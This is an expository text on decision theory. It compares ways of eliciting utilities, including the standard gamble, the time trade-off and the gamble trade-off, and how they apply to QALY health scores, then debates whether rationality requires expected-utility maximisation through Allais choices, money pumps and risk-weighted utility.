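Suppose we have a table of one person's utilities, with Worst at 0, Middle at 40 and Best at 100, but we don't know where the numbers came from. If they came from gambles, the person would give up Middle for a gamble between Best and Worst with any chance of Best above 40 per cent. If they came from judgements of value, the person judges that going from Worst to Middle is 40 per cent of the improvement from Worst to Best. One table can serve both purposes if people's answers to the two kinds of question match. Otherwise, readers have to know how someone made the table before they can use it.

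This matters in medicine, where health economists often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). These are years of life multiplied by a health score from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Researchers get these scores in several ways, and Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010) warn in *Health Utility Bias* that the recommended treatment can depend on which method they use.

### How researchers get the numbers

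The *standard gamble* comes in two forms. The form that put Middle at 40 keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the chance of Best until the person is indifferent. The other form, the *certainty equivalent*, keeps the chance fixed and varies the sure outcome, so it needs outcomes that an interviewer can adjust by small amounts, such as money or years of life. With £0 at 0 and £1,000 at 100, it works like this:

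1. Find the sure sum that the person considers as good as an even chance of £0 or £1,000. If it is £400, then £400 gets a utility of 50.
2. Find the sure sum that is as good as an even chance of £0 or £400. It gets 25.
3. Find the sure sum that is as good as an even chance of £400 or £1,000. It gets 75.
4. Keep halving the gaps until the points are close enough together.

Both forms rely on the expectation rule to turn an indifference into a number.

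*Direct rating* uses no gambles. The person marks Middle on a scale from 0 for Worst to 100 for Best. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, object that even people who follow the expectation rule need not rate outcomes with the numbers that the rule requires. Ratings also depend on what else is on the list. People tend to spread their answers over the whole scale, so the same illness can look worse among mild conditions than among severe ones. Doctor and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221, presumably because 9 is large for a one-digit number.

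In the *time trade-off*, health researchers ask people to imagine living for, say, 20 years in poor health and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is 13, the state of health scores 13/20, or 0.65. The calculation involves no chance, but it assumes that every year of life is worth the same. People who care less about distant years lose little by giving up the last few, so they give up more of them and the score comes out too low.

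Wakker and Deneffe proposed another method, the *gamble trade-off*, which uses gambles but doesn't need the expectation rule. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, used it with economics students in France:

1. Offer a choice between two gambles. One gives a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000. The other gives a one-third chance of some larger sum, otherwise 1,000.
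2. Adjust the larger sum until the student is indifferent. The average answer was 8,048 francs.
3. Put the student's answer in place of the 5,000 francs and ask again. The average answer was now 11,002 francs.
4. Repeat until there are six steps.

The reasoning is the same as for the worker who traded holiday for pay. Each step up makes up for the same loss, which here is getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000. If we treat the averages as one student's answers, and w is the weight that the student gives to the one-third chance, then

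w × [u(8,048) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)]

w × [u(11,002) − u(8,048)] = (1 − w) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the two steps in utility are equal, whatever w is. The method therefore works for both the expectation rule and rank-dependent rules, even if nobody knows the probabilities. It fails for people who look only at the worst result, because they will always choose the gamble that guarantees at least 2,000 francs and so never become indifferent.

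To place Middle, we would build a ladder of equal steps from Worst to Best and find the rung that is as good as Middle. If the ladder has five steps and Middle matches the second rung, Middle's utility is 40. This method takes more questions than the standard gamble, and a careless answer can affect later ones because each answer becomes part of the next question.

### One preference, different numbers

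The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed *prospect theory* to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. They also see outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size, a pattern called *loss aversion*. For the two-outcome gambles in these experiments, the theory matches a rank-dependent rule when both outcomes are gains.

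In earlier studies, people on average weighted a one-third chance at about one third but a two-thirds chance at only about 0.51. If someone finds Middle as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of Best and otherwise Worst, Middle's utility is 67 under the expectation rule but 51 with this weighting. The difference grows if an interviewer uses that answer to place another outcome. An outcome that the person finds as good as a two-thirds chance of Middle and otherwise Worst gets 44 under the expectation rule but only 26 with the weighting.

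Probability weighting can't explain all the inconsistencies. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) gave the same people both forms of the standard gamble. Someone who says that £400 is as good as an even chance of £1,000 should answer "50 per cent" when later asked what chance of £1,000 is as good as £400. This holds however they weight probabilities, because the same weight applies both times. But *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) reports that varying the chance produced systematically higher utilities than varying the sure sum.

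Loss aversion is a possible explanation. When an interviewer asks what chance of Best would make up for giving up Middle, people seem to treat Middle as something they already have. They then see the gamble as a possible gain or a possible loss, and demand a higher chance of Best because the loss matters more to them than the gain.

Wakker and Deneffe's experiments show how large these distortions can be. They used the gamble trade-off to find five outcomes for each person that were equally spaced in utility. The outcomes were years of life after an operation in the first experiment and returns on an investment in the second, which used different people. They also asked each person what chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting each of the outcomes in between for certain.

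| Utility of the rung on the ladder | Matching chance, years of life (20 people) | Matching chance, money (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| 75 | 87.5% | 79.3% |

Under the expectation rule, the matching chances would be 25, 50 and 75 per cent. For years of life, people demanded more than twice the predicted chance to give up the lowest of these rungs. Yet on the ladders, extra years and extra money lost value at similar rates. People's greater caution about their lives therefore seemed to come from how they treated the gambles rather than how they valued the years. Everyone answered the questions about matching chances last, so the order may also have affected their answers.

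### Choices and judgements about money

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker also compared their ladder with judgements that involved no gambles. They asked 47 students what sum would improve on the first rung as much as the first rung improved on 5,000 francs, then continued upward in steps of equal improvement. The table gives the average answers in francs. Six francs were worth about a dollar at the time.

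| Steps up | From choices between gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

In both columns, the steps get larger towards the top, so extra francs mattered less as the sums grew. The judged sums are higher from the second step on, by about 12 per cent at the top, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two measures may still differ, because the students' answers varied widely and a real difference of this size could easily go undetected in a sample of 47.

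Thirty-four of the students also gave certainty equivalents, the sure sums they valued as much as a gamble. For a one-third chance of the top sum on their ladder and 5,000 francs otherwise, the average answer was 10,011 francs, close to the second rung, which the expectation rule predicts. For a two-thirds chance, the rule predicts the fourth rung, at 18,023 francs, but the average answer was 13,329. Giving the two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51 lowered the prediction to about 14,500 francs, and the differences between the methods were no longer significant.

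This suggests that some of the disagreement earlier researchers often found between gambles and judgements may have come from the expectation rule, which they generally used to interpret the gambles. The agreement in this study is more convincing because its researchers took the weight of 0.51 from earlier studies instead of choosing it to fit their own results.

All the money was hypothetical, however, and the agreement is between group averages. Tests on individual students were too noisy to show whether each student's gambles and judgements matched. The gamble trade-off may also lead people to compare steps in value, since they must judge in every question whether an improvement is large enough to offset a fixed loss. The certainty equivalents partly answer this worry because they come from a different kind of question.

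### Utility under risk and over time

Another experiment found much less agreement between numbers from gambles and numbers from choices about when to receive money. In *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) asked 65 students in Rotterdam what sure sum they valued as much as an even chance of two amounts. They also asked what sum today the students valued as much as one payment today plus another in a year. Fifty students in Paris answered similar questions with six-month delays, and had a one in twenty chance of playing out one of their choices about gains for real money.

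For gains, the choices between gambles implied that extra money had diminishing utility, while the choices over time implied that its utility rose in almost a straight line. A student's results in one task also barely predicted their results in the other. The correlation between the two measures of curvature for gains was 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, and neither was significantly different from zero. Probability weighting cannot explain this, because the analysis let students give any weight to a chance or a delay.

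The result doesn't contradict the 2007 experiment, because choices over time are not direct judgements of value. People can also save and borrow, so they may treat payments on different dates as parts of one budget and add them up. But the result counts against using utilities taken from gambles as a general measure of what money is worth. Analysts use them this way when they estimate how much people discount the future.

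### Scores for states of health

Standard gambles usually give a health state a higher score than time trade-offs do. The common explanation is that people value later years less, which lowers only the time trade-off score. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, calls this incomplete because people's departures from expected utility distort both scores. Loss aversion tends to raise both, while probability weighting affects only the standard gamble score.

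Doctor and colleagues combined 27 studies, using direct ratings as a benchmark, and measured the differences in standard deviations. They accept that any one study's ratings are unreliable, but argue that errors caused by the other items on the list vary between studies and should largely cancel out.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings minus time trade-offs | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
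| Ratings minus standard gambles | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.19 |
| Ratings minus corrected standard gambles | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

The corrections in the last row allow for probability weighting and loss aversion. The averages suggest that time trade-offs and corrected gambles both come close to people's judgements of value, if the errors in the ratings cancel. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could have a systematic bias that nobody has found. The similar averages also hide a great deal of disagreement. Doctor and colleagues cite two studies in which the average correlation between the same respondent's ratings and standard gamble scores was only 0.16 and 0.22.

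### Correcting the answers

With a standard gamble, an analyst uses the expectation rule first to infer utilities from people's answers and then to recommend a choice. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose replacing the rule only in the first step. The analyst infers utilities with prospect theory, which describes people's choices better, and then puts these corrected utilities into the expectation rule. They recommend this when the analyst can't go through the inconsistencies in the answers with the person who gave them. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between the utilities from the two forms of the standard gamble.

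The following calculation uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates to correct the utility of Middle for someone who considers it as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Best and a 60 per cent chance of Worst.

1. Take Middle as the reference point and call its utility m. Best is then a gain of 100 − m, and Worst is a loss of m.
2. Find the weights. The formula is w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The 40 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.37, and the 60 per cent chance of a loss gets 0.52.
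3. Multiply the loss by 2.25 to allow for loss aversion. Since the person is indifferent, the gain and loss must balance: 0.37 × (100 − m) = 2.25 × 0.52 × m.
4. Solve for m, which gives 37 ÷ 1.54, or about 24.

The next table applies the same method to other answers. The middle column corrects for probability weighting alone.

| Matching chance of Best | Middle with no correction | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
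|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 37 | 24 |
| 75% | 75 | 57 | 46 |
| 90% | 90 | 71 | 65 |

With Middle at 24, the expectation rule still ranks G above S, but other recommendations change. If the alternative to Middle is a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of Best and a 70 per cent chance of Worst, the rule now favors the gamble by 30 to 24. The correction therefore leads the analyst to recommend a gamble that the person would turn down, because they would give up Middle only for at least a 40 per cent chance of Best.

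Correcting with standard estimates does not always make the methods agree. The correction changes Wakker and Deneffe's averages for years of life from 53.5, 69.8 and 87.5 to about 31, 42 and 61. The corresponding utilities on the ladder were 25, 50 and 75, so the lowest figure is now much closer, but the other two have been overcorrected and are too low.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured each person's probability weighting, loss aversion and valuation of extra years instead of using standard estimates. They asked 97 students to imagine reaching 50 in full health and then living with an illness until 70.

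| State of health | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight trouble walking and with usual activities | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate trouble walking, slight trouble with usual activities, slight pain | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Moderate trouble walking and with usual activities, slight trouble with self-care, severe pain | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

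After the correction, the differences between the methods were no longer significant. But when Lipman and colleagues fitted standard formulas to each person's answers instead, gaps of about 0.1 remained. They note that such formulas had more success in earlier studies, including *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004).

The corrected scores are also surprisingly low. A score of 0.49 for the mildest state means that a year with slight trouble walking and doing usual activities is worth only about half a year in full health. The Dutch national figure for the same state is 0.876. Young, healthy students may judge illness more harshly than other people, but their uncorrected score was already well below the national figure, and the correction moved it further away. The two methods could therefore both be wrong even though they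 agree with each other.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues ran a harder test, using five methods with 65 students in Spain. Two of the methods compared one gamble with another. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) introduced this approach to avoid the special appeal of certainty. When one option was certain, the typical student considered 24 years in one state of health as good as a 68 per cent chance of 24 years in full health, with death otherwise. This puts the value of the state at 0.68. But when both options were gambles, a 35 per cent chance of the same state was only as good as a 17 per cent chance of full health, which puts its value at 17/35, or 0.49.

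The researchers then looked for the parameter values that brought the five methods closest together under each theory. Prospect theory did best, but between one and four of the ten pairs of methods still differed significantly, depending on the state and the number of years. Under the expectation rule, with every year counting the same, six to nine pairs differed. Because the parameters were chosen to make the methods agree, the differences that remained under prospect theory suggest that other influences were at work too. The two methods that compared gambles with gambles, however, agreed under the simple expectation rule. Asking people to compare gambles with each other may therefore be a better remedy than correcting their answers afterwards.

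### What the correction assumes

An analyst has to know which rule people follow before correcting their answers. In the example, Middle is worth 37 if the person only weights probabilities, and 24 if they are also averse to losses and use Middle as their reference point. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may compare everything with full health instead, in which case their formulas do not apply.

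The analyst also has to decide which rule people *ought* to follow. If people misunderstand what a 60 per cent chance is, a correction is easy to justify, since they would presumably want the mistake fixed. Others may understand the odds and still want to avoid the risk. If their caution is reasonable, the analyst should combine their corrected utilities with a rank-dependent rule rather than the expectation rule. Suppose someone only weights probabilities and has a corrected utility of 37 for Middle. An analyst using the expectation rule would recommend a 38 per cent chance of Best over Middle, but the person's own rule requires 40 per cent. Prospect theory describes how people choose, so it can't settle whether they should choose that way. Lipman and colleagues explicitly avoid calling loss aversion irrational.

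### Consequences for the three views

People who think the expectation rule defines utility can accept a mismatch between gambles and judgements of value, because they never claimed that the numbers measured value. It is more serious for them when one set of gambles puts a state of health at 0.68 and another puts it at 0.49, because no single number then fits all the person's choices. They cannot simply adopt the corrected number, because it does not match the choices either. They can ask the person to reconsider until the answers agree, which is how Wakker and Deneffe intended analysts to use their method.

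The experiments give more support to the view that outcomes have value before any gamble. If people draw on the same values when they gamble and when they make judgements, the two kinds of number should be closer once researchers allow for probability weighting. On average, this happened in the 2007 experiment. Dyer and Sarin described caution by bending a person's values into a separate utility curve, but these results suggest that much of that bend may come from how people treat probabilities. Comparing the numbers can't settle whether the view is true, because a mismatch could come from a further attitude to risk, and agreement could come from people using the same shortcut for both kinds of question.

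Those who interpret utilities, beliefs and the decision rule together can cite the corrections as an example, because the same answer puts Middle at 40, 37 or 24 depending on what else the analyst assumes about the person. But an analyst who can adjust enough of these assumptions can make many sets of answers agree. Agreement is better evidence when the weights come from separate measurements, as in Lipman and colleagues' study, than when researchers choose them to make the methods agree. The experiment on risk and time also suggests that some people may be best interpreted as having one set of utilities for gambles and another for payments over time.

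## Does rationality require the expectation rule?

An analyst who puts someone's corrected utilities into the expectation rule may recommend a gamble that the person would refuse. This recommendation is easier to defend if averaging is the only rational way to choose between gambles. Utilities would then also have a default reading, because a rational person could only combine numbers such as 0, 40 and 100 by averaging them, and the rule would not need to be stated alongside them.

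### Two versions of the requirement

Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility". On the narrow reading, people already have utilities and should prefer the option with the highest average utility. On the wide reading, their preferences should match the averages of some utility function, no matter which one.

Suppose someone values Worst, Middle and Best at 0, 40 and 100 but ranks gambles by the average square root of these values. They choose S over G because the average is 6.32 for S and 5 for G. This choice is a mistake on the narrow reading, because G has the higher average value, but not on the wide reading, because 0, 6.32 and 10 form a utility function whose averages match all the person's preferences.

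The readings also differ over how to repair an inconsistency. Buchak imagines a car buyer who would pay $200 more for a car with a radio, but would not pay $200 to have a radio installed in a car without one. Suppose the buyer's other choices suggest that the $200 matters more to them than the radio. On the narrow reading, they should stop being willing to pay the extra $200. On the wide reading, they could also stay willing to pay it and change their other preferences to fit.

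Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports at most the wide reading. It shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms can be described as maximizing the expectation of some utility function, but not that people should average the utilities they already have. This is one reason Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, deny that such theorems can justify the expectation rule. Even the wide reading is right only if rationality requires the axioms, of which independence is the most disputed.

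### Independence and the Allais choices

Savage's version of independence for events, the *sure-thing principle*, requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what happens in circumstances where both have the same outcome. A common defence contrasts gambles with meals, where rice can make curry better because the diner eats both. Someone who bets on a coin never gets both the heads and tails outcomes, so it is hard to see how one could affect the value of the other.

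Allais thought a rational person could violate the expectation rule, and in 1953 he published a pair of choices to show why. In a version with dollar prizes, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered balls is drawn from an urn. A person chooses between options A and B, and then separately between C and D.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
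| B | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. The sure-thing principle forbids this combination because balls 12–100 give the same result for both options in each pair, and on the other balls A is the same as C and B is the same as D.

No utilities for these three prizes fit both preferences under the expectation rule. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, the utility of winning $5 million be 100, and the utility of winning $1 million be m.

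1. A preference for A over B requires m > 0.10 × 100 + 0.89m, so 0.11m must be more than 10.
2. A preference for D over C requires 0.10 × 100 > 0.11m, so 0.11m must be less than 10.

If someone squares probabilities instead, any utility m between about 33 and 83 fits both choices. B is worth 0.99² × m + 0.10² × (100 − m), which is less than m when m is above about 33. D is worth 0.10² × 100 = 1 and C is worth 0.11² × m, so D is worth more than C when m is below about 83.

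Mongin and Baccelli stress that Allais was making a claim about rationality, and that he gave reasons for it. One is that A guarantees a large sum, which may be worth more than a chance at an even larger one. Neither C nor D guarantees anything, and their chances of nothing are almost the same, so the choice between them can rest on which prize is larger. Allais also thought that a 1 per cent chance of nothing matters more when it is the only such chance, as in B, than when it is added to an 89 per cent chance. If so, what happens on balls 12–100 does affect how much ball 11 matters.

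Savage, who laid the choices out by ball number, thought this combination of choices was irrational and that people should correct it. The comparison with meals supports his view only in part. It shows that outcomes on different balls cannot improve each other the way rice improves curry, but not that it is irrational to care how good and bad outcomes are spread across the balls. Critics of the expectation rule also need to show only that choosing as Allais did is reasonable, not that everyone should do so.

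### Attitude to risk as a third element

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, treats attitude to risk as a third element in preference, beside utilities and beliefs. The rank-dependent rule already applied to the start-up gives an act with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, in order from worst to best, a *risk-weighted expected utility* of

u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

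where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, and r is the risk function. On Buchak's view, people are free to have their own risk functions, just as they have their own utilities. Averaging is then one rational attitude among many.

Expected utility theory lacks this element, so it treats two kinds of caution alike. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person has no use for a second cup of coffee, while another would enjoy it but hates to risk having none. The theory has to describe both as getting less utility from the second cup than from the first.

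The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. If extra money never becomes more valuable as wealth grows, refusing the small bet at every level means that a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value each time wealth grows by $210. Even an enormous gain then adds only a limited amount of utility. Someone who values every dollar equally but squares probabilities also refuses the small bet, yet accepts the large one if the gain is above $3,000.

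Buchak's theory has its own axioms and representation theorem. Its version of the sure-thing principle applies only to acts under which the possible circumstances have the same order from best to worst. Ball 11 is worse than ball 12 for someone holding B but better for someone holding C, so the Allais choices do not violate the restricted principle.

### Exploitation by a series of trades

Even if the Allais choices seem reasonable, they might leave people open to exploitation. Buchak and the philosopher Rachael Briggs use the name Rhoda for someone who squares probabilities. Suppose Rhoda values winning nothing at 0, $1 million at 50 and $5 million at 100, and holds a ticket for B.

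1. A dealer offers to exchange B for A for a small fee. A is worth 50 to Rhoda and B is worth 49.5, so she pays.
2. Someone draws the ball and tells her only whether its number is between 1 and 11.
3. If the number is higher, she gets $1 million. B would have given her the same without the fee.
4. If the number is between 1 and 11, B now offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 100, or about 83. She pays another fee to get B back.

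Whatever happens, Rhoda ends up with what B would have given her anyway, minus one or two fees. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. Those who argue from money pumps often treat the lost money as a symptom of a deeper fault, which is valuing the same thing differently depending on whether it comes as a package or as a series of trades.

The trades work only if Rhoda takes each offer without looking ahead. If she foresees that she will buy B back, she can refuse the first exchange and keep her ticket. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated* choice. Or she can buy A and stick to her plan when the dealer returns, which they call *resolute* choice. She then pays one fee and gets the certain million she wanted.

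Briggs argues that Rhoda still loses something by using sophisticated choice. Suppose she can choose between A and B now, or can first learn whether the ball is between 1 and 11 and receive a bonus worth 0.1. She knows that if the answer is yes, she will take B. Waiting therefore amounts to getting B plus the bonus, which is worth 49.6, so she turns down the free information and the bonus and takes A, worth 50. Yet she could have accepted both and then chosen A, which would have been worth 50.1.

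Buchak replies that no single choice open to Rhoda would have secured that result. If each moment's self decides for itself, the earlier Rhoda cannot make the later one take A, any more than she could make another person take it. Two people who each do the best they can may also end up with a result that is worse for both, without either being irrational. Those who think that one person makes plans and carries them out can recommend resolute choice instead. But a resolute Rhoda has to stick to her earlier plan and refuse B, even when she would now prefer it. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who do not maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides the consequences still ahead of them.

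The money pump therefore does not show that Rhoda must lose money, though she does give up something to avoid the loss. The argument also supports only the wide reading, because the person who averages the square roots of their values satisfies independence and would not fall for these trades, while ignoring the averages of the values themselves.

### Averages in the long run

An older argument starts from values that people already have, so it is relevant to the narrow reading. If someone repeats a gamble many times and the results are independent, the average result will very probably be close to the expectation. The table shows what happens if a person repeatedly chooses between S and G, always takes the same option and adds up the results.

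| Rounds | Total from S | Average total from G | Chance that G gives more | Value of all the Gs together if one squares probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 8 | 320 | 400 | 64% | 321 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 97% | 4,718 |

Rhoda prefers S in a single round. But if she has to choose one option for all eight rounds, she narrowly prefers G, and over a hundred rounds she strongly prefers it. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, uses this kind of result to argue that moral decisions should follow expected value. All but the most risk-averse people would want the whole series of such decisions to follow expected value, and Zhao thinks our preference about the series should guide each choice in it.

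The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to long-run arguments. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and each time the possible outcomes are different. The results of separate choices may also be connected, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. A long run of bad luck is also possible, however unlikely.

The table also assumes that values add up from round to round. This is plausible if each round saves some number of lives, but much less so if each round pays money to the same person. Where values add up, the argument gives Rhoda a good reason to choose G in each round if she expects to face many rounds, but less reason if there will be only one.

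The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also starts from given values but doesn't rely on repetition. He treats the value a person assigns to an act as an estimate of how the act will turn out. Buchak illustrates the argument with a bet that pays 100 on heads and another that pays 100 on tails. A person who averages values each bet at 50, while Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors total 5,000 for the averager (50² + 50²) and 6,250 for Rhoda (75² + 25²). Rhoda's estimates are therefore worse overall.

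Buchak answers that decision theory should rank acts, and that the ranking need not come from accurate estimates. Rhoda also cares more about avoiding errors when the true value is low. The result also depends on squaring the errors. If we add the errors without squaring them, both people are off by 100. So the argument will persuade only those who already think that an act's value should be an estimate and that a large error is disproportionately bad.

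### Putting risk into the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can accommodate the Allais choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing from B may be worse than getting nothing from D, because the person who chose B gave up a certain million. If $1 million has a utility of 90 and "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −20, A beats B by 90 to 89.9, and D beats C by 10 to 9.9. The regret needed depends on the other utilities. If $1 million had a utility of 50, the utility of "nothing, with regret" would have to be below −450.

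Mongin and Baccelli object that this only removes the contradiction and does not explain the choices. If disappointment matters, it should also affect someone who wins $1 million from B and misses the $5 million. They also split the gambles into two stages, so that both B and D give an 11 per cent chance of a second gamble, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Someone who loses at that stage has missed the same prize in both cases, so Mongin and Baccelli see no reason to add regret only to B.

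A defender could reply that only the person who took B gave up a certain million. But this reply makes a past chance matter after the result is known. Stefánsson and Bradley prove in *How Valuable are Chances?* that if past chances should not matter, and people's beliefs match the chances they know about, then the value of a chance must be proportional to its size. That proportionality is the core of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. So this kind of regret conflicts with an assumption that would justify averaging the utilities of ordinary outcomes.

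Pettigrew redescribes outcomes in a more general way, by including in each one the act that led to it. Rhoda gives Best a weight of ¼ in G, half its probability, so "Best from G" gets half of Best's utility. She gives Worst a weight of ¾, so "Worst from G" gets one and a half times Worst's utility. Averaging the new utilities, weighted by probability, then reproduces her ranking of S and G. Pettigrew concludes that she was maximising expected utility all along.

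Buchak concedes that the method is consistent but doubts that its numbers mean anything. Adding 100 to all of Rhoda's original utilities leaves her choices the same but changes how the new outcomes compare.

| Original utilities | Worst from G | Middle from S | Best from G | Average for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 100 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| 100, 140, 200 | 150 | 140 | 100 | 125 |

S wins in both rows, but Best from G has the highest number in the top row and the lowest in the bottom row. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes Rhoda likes more, the new utilities do not reflect it.

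Redescription can also remove almost any inconsistency. Buchak retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle, but the circle disappears if staying at home instead of going to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

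This seems fair to Maurice. But Johanna Thoma, in another handbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, warns against allowing such distinctions without limit. If every outcome includes what the person turned down, nobody can face the same outcome in two different choices, so no choices can reveal an inconsistency. Everyone would then satisfy the axioms automatically, and requiring them to do so would rule nothing out.

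Philosophers have therefore proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different. Broome distinguishes them only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier distinguishes them if the person actually prefers one, and Philip Pettit if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid. Under Broome's rule, we can't say whether the Allais choices violate the axioms until we settle whether it is rational to mind giving up a guaranteed million.

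Pettigrew's defence is awkward for someone reading a table of utilities, because it saves the expectation rule but gives up the three numbers for Worst, Middle and Best. The reader would need a separate number for Best in every gamble that might lead to it, and working out those numbers requires Rhoda's risk function.

### Dominance with an uncertain background

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from a much weaker requirement than independence, that we reject any option that another stochastically dominates. Considered on their own, neither S nor G dominates the other, so the requirement doesn't settle the choice between them. But Tarsney shows that the option with the higher expected value can become dominant when we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains. People who care about the total value in the world are usually very unsure about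 this.

Suppose the rest of the world adds an unknown amount of value that doesn't depend on the choice. This amount is as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance that it lies more than a given distance from zero halves each time that distance grows by 139 points. The table gives the chance that the total reaches various levels. It also includes a long shot, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000,000 points and otherwise adds nothing.

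| Total of at least | With S | With G | With the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| 0 | 59.1% | 59.8% | 50.1% |
| 40 | 50.0% | 51.9% | 41.0% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| 400 | 8.3% | 9.0% | 6.9% |

G now has a better chance than S of reaching every level, including those not in the table, so it dominates S. The background blurs the difference between getting 0 and getting 40 enough that G's higher average outweighs it at every level. Rhoda's rule respects dominance, so if she includes the background in her calculation, she must choose G too.

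An extreme gamble like the long shot has an expected value of 1,000, which is 25 times that of S, but it does not dominate S. Tarsney regards this as an advantage because many people find it implausible that a tiny chance of an enormous prize should outweigh everything else.

The result depends on the shape of the uncertainty. With this type of background, G dominates S only if the halving distance is at least about 85 points. With a bell curve, however wide, G never dominates S, because extreme totals become unlikely too quickly. The argument also doesn't apply to people who care only about what their own choice adds.

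More importantly for the meaning of utilities, Tarsney's argument assumes a cardinal measure of value. Dominance depends only on the order of the totals, but calculating those totals requires adding the 40 from S to the value of the rest of the world. Taking square roots of the values first would give different sums and could give a different verdict. Utilities derived from gambles can't supply the measure, because they presuppose the expectation rule that the argument is meant to support. The argument therefore can't make numbers measure amounts of value, though it can help someone whose numbers already do.

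### Which numbers may be averaged

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and everyone ought to maximise expected utility, it matters which numbers we average. The cautious chooser who valued Worst, Middle and Best at 0, 60 and 100 had gamble-based utilities of 0, 75 and 100. Suppose this person can have either Middle for certain or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Best and a 30 per cent chance of Worst. If we average the values, the gamble scores 70 and Middle scores 60, so they should take the gamble. If we average the gamble-based utilities, the gamble still scores 70 but Middle scores 75, so they should take Middle.

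Both calculations use the expectation rule. The wide reading supports the calculation with 75, because the averages of its numbers match the chooser's preferences. Averaging the values instead requires a further argument that people's choices between gambles should depend only on how much they value the outcomes, as Harsanyi believed. The independence axiom and money-pump arguments do not provide one. Long-run averages and Tarsney's argument come closer, but only for values that add up across rounds or across the world.

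On either reading, we must convert numbers that someone worked out with a different rule before we can use them. Squaring probabilities turned a matching chance of 40 per cent into a utility of 16 for Middle. A reader who then averages, as rationality supposedly requires, will conclude that the person should give up Middle for any chance of Best above 16 per cent, when the person asked for 40 per cent.

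## Can utilities fixed by gambles be added across people?

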